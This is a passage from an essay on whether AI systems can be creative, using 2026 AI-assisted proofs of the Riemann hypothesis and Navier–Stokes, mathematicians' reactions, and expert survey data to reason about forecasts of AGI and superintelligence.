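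The narrower claim may still be true of present systems. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians develop taste, a sense of which questions and techniques are promising, by struggling with open problems, and that this struggle also produces new conjectures. The famous results of 2026 provide little evidence about whether machines can acquire such taste, because people had already chosen the problems. To test this, researchers would have to let a system propose its own conjectures and see whether mathematicians found them worth years of work.

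In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago who blogs as Persiflage (2026), described the discovery in a way that gives little credit to either partner. He borrowed Daniel Litt's comparison of mathematics to the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. In this comparison, Alpöge found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf. Calegari later agreed with a reader that this wrongly suggested a lack of agency, and said he did not know how to judge Alpöge's achievement.

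The picture also leaves out how hard it is to find the right book. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of just 1,000 characters, and nearly all of them are nonsense. The library contains every novel and every theory too, so if finding a book there is not creative, no author has ever been creative.

### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, said mathematicians knew it was correct but did not know what it was. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics, like the rest of science, is about asking "why?", and that this proof did not answer that question at all. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects this and other reactions.

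These complaints concern whether *people* understand the proof, though they can sound like the inner-life version, which says that Claude lacks understanding. The messy Lean code doesn't settle whether that is true, and a clear paper wouldn't have either.

Twenty-five Fields medallists had raised a similar concern in September, after OpenAI's model solved a famous problem about fluid flow. In a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because people could hardly do it without gaining new insight. If machines produce solutions faster than anyone can digest them, mathematicians may gain many theorems without understanding much more mathematics.

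This is a good reason not to judge the health of mathematics by the number of solved problems, but it is not an argument that machines can't be creative, and the medallists do not present it as one. They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, and they write about "AI-conceived ideas". They worry that such ideas will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject.

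Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks the objections will look weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already accept arguments too long for any one person to absorb. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, whose proof took decades and fills thousands of pages. He argues that interpreting an AI's proof may take many mathematicians, as it sometimes does for a human proof.

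Work on the Riemann proof so far supports Nguyen more than the pessimists. Rubinstein's account has been joined by two explanations in ordinary mathematical language, each more than a thousand pages long, though nobody has independently reviewed them in full. On November 29, nine days after Alpöge's announcement, the company Axiom Math extended the method to further zeta functions, taking three known theorems as given. AI also helped with much of the explaining, which the medallists consider the most important work.

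*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Tao's argument that mathematicians should care less about who proves a result first and more about giving the result its "right proof rather than its first proof". Calegari draws a hopeful conclusion from the same distinction. He writes that a proof and an understanding of it used to arrive together, and that now that they are separate, "the work on RH [the Riemann hypothesis] can begin".

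Some critics even deny that the result is mathematics. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a triumph for helicopters but would have nothing to do with mountaineering, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* Her comparison works if the point of mathematics is the process of finding a proof. But the performance claim is about whether the machine can reach the result, and in her comparison it does. Unlike a helicopter flight, which leaves no path for climbers, the Lean code contains every step, so people can look for an easier proof.

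In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede propose that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By this definition, 17 million lines that nobody can read are not a proof, no matter how many programs accept them. But the same argument would become a proof as soon as somebody explained it well enough, even if Claude did nothing more. Whether it counts as a proof would then depend on how well people understand it, which is a poor guide to whether the machine that found it was creative.

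## How do these disagreements change forecasts of superintelligence?

Someone who thinks machines cannot be creative will usually expect superintelligence later than others do, or not at all. How their forecast changes depends on what they doubt. If they doubt that human-level machines are possible, they should assign a lower probability to superintelligence by any given date. If they doubt that machines can have original ideas, they may expect particular achievements to take longer, or expect AI research to slow for lack of ideas. If they only think that machines have no inner life, their forecast need not change.

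### What a chance of "never" does to the date

The chance that machines reach a milestone by a given year is the chance they ever reach it times the chance they reach it by then if they ever do. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP experts gave a median 80% chance of agreement before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that agreement happens, their median forecasts were a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. A straight line between those dates puts the overall 50% point in 2057, seven years after the conditional one.

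The table keeps the panel's conditional dates and changes only the chance that the milestone comes at all.

| Chance before 2100 | Conditional chance needed | Year the overall chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2050 |
| 90% | 56% | 2053 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 2057 |
| 70% | 71% | 2062 |
| Below 50% | More than 100% | Not before 2100 |

A little doubt about whether AGI will ever come moves the date by which someone gives it a 50% chance by a few years. Someone who thinks it will probably never come has no such date, so a survey that reports only years can easily lose its most skeptical respondents. Müller and Bostrom left out the "never" answers, which made little difference to their 50% date, but doing the same with a more skeptical group could badly distort the result.

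The 2057 date is an illustration, not the panel's own forecast. "Before 2100" is only a stand-in for "ever". Multiplying separate medians also ignores the possibility that people who doubt AGI will ever come may expect it later if it does.

On the same figures, ten or fifteen years without AGI would be weak evidence for "never". Suppose 2039 arrives without AGI. The chance that it would come later in the century was originally 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, and the chance that it would not come before 2100 was 20%. The probability of AGI before 2100 is now 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%, only five points lower than before. If 2065 also passes without AGI, the probability falls to 50%.

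Superintelligence requires more than human-level AI, since a machine could match good professionals without greatly exceeding the best. If human-level AI has to come first, superintelligence can't be more likely than human-level AI by any given date.

### Forecasts for a million-dollar problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports LEAP panelists' estimates of how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, another. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the survey.

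The experts' median forecast was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. But for 2040, a quarter of them gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. Superforecasters and the public gave forecasts similar to the experts'.

The question has strict rules. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, print them in full:

- The Clay Mathematics Institute must credibly report that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI.
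- To decide whether the help was substantial, five mathematicians who specialize in the field vote on a statement. A majority must agree that AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI."
- Without a credible report from the institute, the answer is "No".

The word "original" makes the creativity objection part of the scoring. If three of the five mathematicians thought AI had only rearranged known ideas, they could vote that it had not substantially assisted, even if the proof was correct.

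The Clay Mathematics Institute is also deliberately slow to consider solutions. Its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* first require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians around the world.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a "Yes" for 2027 would need a published solution by the end of 2025 and prompt approval two years later. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Because the 2% reflects this timing requirement, it is almost no evidence of how creative he thought AI was.

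### Creativity as a reason for a low number

Other panelists gave low forecasts because they thought AI lacked the necessary abilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, they often wrote that the problems need "deep conceptual breakthroughs" and "truly out of the box thinking". Some said that pattern matching does not lead to the necessary creativity, and several called for entirely new architectures. One specialist wrote that the AI of the time could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy.

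This is the recombination version of the creativity objection, stated as a forecast. Most of these panelists were arguing about present methods, and few of their reasons would support a forecast of "never". A person who thinks AI needs a new architecture can still give a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2040 if they expect someone to invent that architecture.

Panelists with high forecasts stressed that mathematics has a clear structure and that computers can check proofs. Many also cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. On the other side, one expert quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them.

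Not every low forecast depended on creativity. Some panelists pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and others relied on the two-year rule. The summary does not include a count of how many people gave each reason, so we can't tell from it how much the creativity objection lowered the median.

### What two early proofs can show

On September 8, 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, and that another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem.

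The experts who gave 10% for 2027 may still get a good score. Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day of the announcement, the two-year wait would last until September 2028. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where "Yes" counts as 1 and "No" as 0. A lower score is better. If the answer for 2027 is "No", a 10% forecast scores an excellent 0.1² = 0.01. If the answer for 2030 is "Yes", a 20% forecast scores a poor (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. An expert who gave both numbers because they thought AI lacked creativity would then have scored well for 2027 because of the two-year wait, not because they were right about creativity.

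Even the answer for 2030 is uncertain. The institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, and its president, Martin Bridson, said it drew up the prize rules "in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes. The institute could still recognize the solution, because it does not accept direct submissions.

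The institute's decision doesn't affect the argument about creativity, because AI did the mathematics either way. Anyone who said that AI could not help solve these problems because they need deep conceptual breakthroughs was wrong about what the problems need, what AI can do, or both. We can't tell which from the proofs alone, because a problem may turn out to need less new thinking than everyone expected.

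How much such a person should change their mind depends on how firmly their theory ruled out the result. Suppose a panelist, Priya, thought in 2025 that AI was as likely as not to need a new architecture for such work. If she put the chance of a solution by the end of 2026 at 2% with that need and 30% without it, the proofs raise her confidence that no new architecture is needed from 50% to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.02), or about 94%. But if she had put the first chance at 15%, because one of the problems might be easier than it looked, her confidence rises only to 67%.

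One early result also can't prove that a 20% forecast was unreasonable, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The second proof isn't a fully separate test, because both proofs came from the same rapid improvement in models. The specialist who described the AI of August 2025 as uncreative may have been right about those systems, but expecting later ones to have the same weakness for years was doubtful.

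The case against the low forecasts is stronger when combined with other forecasting errors. In late 2025, LEAP experts predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test apparently had only 15 problems, so the model solved five, while several models had previously solved three between them. The institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older tests. Experts therefore seem to have been too cautious about checkable tasks in general, not only about tasks that need creativity.

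Forecasters outside the panel were just as surprised. According to thezvi, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in 2035 just one week before the Riemann proof, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. Many users don't update their forecasts often, so they probably expected a proof somewhat sooner than their forecasts showed.

After the proof, some people may have changed their minds too much. On one prediction market, the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had thought 5% was too low, called the change an overreaction. Proving one theorem is some evidence of how good AI is at mathematics, but another problem may be far harder. It is even weaker evidence of how good AI is at work that nobody can check as reliably as a proof.

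### If a tenth of research stays human

Creativity could also affect when superintelligence arrives, through its role in AI research. If machines can do that research, they may help build better machines, which then do the research even faster. If machines can't have original ideas, people will have to supply them, and progress will be limited by how quickly people can do so.

For *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute interviewed experts about what stopped AI from automating most cognitive work. Most agreed that AI's failure to generate original, scientifically valuable insights was a major shortcoming. Attempts to build AI agents that write scientific papers had mostly produced recycled ideas or uninteresting hypotheses. Some experts thought this shortcoming mattered especially because AI that assists with or automates AI research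 was one of the most likely paths to AGI.

AISI mostly interviewed people who think scaling up LLMs will be enough to reach AGI, so the complaint did not come from committed skeptics. But the full report, *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues), dates its description of AI's "low capacity for original insights" to September 2025, a year before the famous proofs.

A simple formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, shows how such a weakness could limit progress. Suppose AI takes over a share a of the work and does it k times as fast as people, while the rest continues at the old speed. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

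S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

A research project might need nine months of programming and experiments and one month of thinking up ideas. If AI speeds up only the programming and experiments, and does them ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 months instead of ten, a speed-up of about 5.3 times. If AI does them a hundred times as fast, the speed-up is about 9.2 times. It can't exceed tenfold, because the ideas still take a month.

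The limit assumes that the tenth is fixed, and there is little reason to think it is. That share reflects how people divide their time when experiments are slow and expensive. If AI made experiments nearly free, researchers could test a thousand mediocre ideas instead of spending a month on a single good one. They might also use AI to help with the thinking. Doubling the speed of the last tenth would raise the limit from ten to twenty, and cutting that tenth to a hundredth would raise it to a hundred.

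Other parts of research could limit the speed-up further. Training a large model takes time and many computer chips, however clever the people or machines running it are. If waiting for computers takes up half of a project and nothing shortens that wait, the project can't go more than twice as fast. Even a machine as original as Einstein would face this limit unless it found a way to use less computing or get more of it.

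A limit on the speed of progress also doesn't imply a limit on what machines can eventually do. If people working at the present pace would need thirty years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, a tenfold speed-up would still reduce that to three. A critic who says superintelligence will never arrive would have to argue that some necessary idea is beyond both machines and the people working with them.

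The shortage of ideas also matters less if AI progress depends less on new ideas. Heitmann and colleagues write that much of the progress up to 2025 came from using more computing power, and that it is uncertain how much future progress will need new research. If more computing power is enough, machines could become much better without having any original ideas about AI.

The two Millennium results suggest that the human share can change quickly. For Navier–Stokes, AI relied on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called those two the heroes. The agents overcame the remaining obstacle in days, which fits the idea that human insight is slow and machine work is fast. Ten weeks later, Claude supplied many of the ideas for the Riemann proof as well as the labor. The two proofs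 came from different companies and concern different subjects, so they don't establish a trend, but they make it look unlikely that the human share will stay fixed at a tenth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He is right that much of AI research is testable, since a new training method either improves a model's results or doesn't. But testing can take far longer than checking a proof. In the experiments by Si and colleagues, a researcher spent about 100 hours trying out each idea, and the LLM's ideas turned out worse than they looked on paper. Those ideas came from a 2024 model, but they are better evidence on this question than a theorem about primes because they were about AI research itself.

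Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments reconsider their plans if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. By Amdahl's law, automating half of the work can at most double the speed of research if the other half takes as long as before. Going from 90% to 99% would raise the limit from ten times to a hundred times the original speed. The last few percent therefore matter most for very fast progress, and they may well include coming up with original ideas.

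### From HLMI to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom asked experts to assume that HLMI will exist and to estimate how soon superintelligence would follow. For this question, they defined superintelligence as machines that greatly surpass "every human in most professions". The median estimates were a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and 75% within thirty, and the means were 19% and 62%.

Participants in the conferences on AGI, the largest group, gave a median probability of 90% that the step to superintelligence would happen within thirty years, while the most cited AI authors gave 50%. The abstract says that experts expect the step to take less than thirty years, which describes the first group much better than the second.

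These probabilities also depend on HLMI arriving. Among respondents who gave a year, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040. Multiplying 50% by 75% gives about a 38% chance that HLMI arrives by 2040 and superintelligence follows within thirty years. The chance of superintelligence by 2070 would be higher, because HLMI could arrive after 2040 and still lead to superintelligence by 2070. For the most cited authors, the same calculation gives a 25% chance that HLMI arrives by 2050 and superintelligence follows within thirty years.

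A shortage of original ideas could slow this step if HLMI means what it meant in that survey. A machine that can do the work of most professions as well as a typical human may still be worse than the best AI researchers at finding new ideas. If the remaining human work limited the speed-up to tenfold, the step could take two years only if it would have taken people alone twenty years or less.

Under Grace and colleagues' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), however, machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those tasks include having ideas for AI research, so once such machines exist, there is no remaining tenth of the research that only people can do well. A lack of creativity would then delay HLMI rather than the step from HLMI to superintelligence. Two forecasters who disagree about how quickly superintelligence will follow may just be measuring from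 different starting points.

More recent figures from LEAP provide only indirect evidence about the step. In 2025 the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid progress" as the best description of 2030. Murphy and colleagues describe this as a scenario in which AI can surpass the best human minds. It differs from the slow scenario partly in AI's creativity. It includes a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and an album good enough for a Grammy, whereas in the slow scenario AI produces mediocre creative work and rarely finds new, workable solutions to difficult problems.

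By late 2026, AI had already exceeded the slow scenario in mathematics, though perhaps not at the required cost. Murphy and colleagues count an ability only if using it costs no more than paying a suitable professional for the same amount of time. According to Quanta Magazine, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing for Navier–Stokes cost several million dollars, which is more than any mathematician earns in 88 hours.

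In spring 2026, LEAP experts put the chance that AI will affect the planet as much as the rise of humans did by 2040 at 11% on average. This is the highest level on a scale of technological impact. Superintelligence might have an effect that large, but AI could also have one without being superintelligent, so the 11% is at best a rough guide to the chance of superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the summer of 2025.

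### Why a missing inner life changes no date by itself

Suppose a forecaster becomes convinced that no machine will ever feel or understand anything. Whether this should change her forecast depends on how she completes this sum:

P(machine performs) = P(inner life) × P(performs, if inner life) + P(no inner life) × P(performs, if no inner life)

Suppose a forecaster becomes convinced that machines will have no inner life. If she thinks they have a 60% chance of making a great discovery by 2040 with or without one, her forecast stays at 60%. If she thinks the chance is 60% with an inner life and 5% without one, her forecast falls to 5%. The drop comes entirely from her belief that the discovery requires an inner life, which is the missing premise in the inner-life version of the creativity objection.

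A minority of the researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues hold that premise about important scientific theories and profound books. Superintelligence has to be better than the best people in virtually every cognitive domain, so doubts about machine feelings give this minority, but not the majority, a reason to expect it later.

Forecasts of what other people will say, like those LEAP panelists made about AGI, are an exception. Some of the panelists' colleagues may refuse to call anything intelligent if they think it understands nothing, and a forecaster who expects many to refuse should give a lower number.

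### The spread of forecasts in 2026

Some leaders of AI companies have forecast much faster progress than most experts. The Forecasting Research Institute lists several examples. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who leads xAI, gave a chance of about 100% that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

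Musk also wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025. It had not done so even by April 2026, when METR found the best model unreliable on software tasks that take an expert a few hours. The other predicted dates had not passed by late 2026.

Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power give dates between those of these leaders and those of the experts on the LEAP panel. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that both methods put AGI in the 2030s. They also note that forecasts have moved earlier with every method, although no method has a long record of predictions that can be scored.

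| Who | When | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | December 2024 | AI exceeds all humans combined | About 100% by 2030 |
| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
| Markets and computing models | Early 2026 | AGI, variously defined | 2030s |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
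| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 50% by about 2057, as calculated above |
| Landgrebe and Smith | 2026 | AGI | Never |

Only the first row describes anything like superintelligence, and the others use different standards. But differences in definition can't explain why the forecasts range from 2026 to never. Landgrebe and Smith think AGI needs models that people can't obtain, while the company leaders expect methods much like the present ones to work.

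Many critics of the Riemann proof don't fit in this table. The Week quotes The Post's opinion that AI has made mathematical expertise more valuable. It also quotes the mathematician Nestor Guillen, who compares problem solving to dancing or writing poetry, which people won't stop doing. Both are claims about what people will still want or need to do. Somebody could agree with Guillen and also expect superintelligence in 2030, since people still play chess even though computers are better at it.

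The LEAP experts answered before either Millennium result, so they may now forecast earlier dates. But settling the argument about creativity would not make everyone forecast the same date. Murphy and colleagues analyzed the questions in LEAP's first three surveys that let panelists express uncertainty. They found that disagreement between experts explained 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty explained the other 49%.
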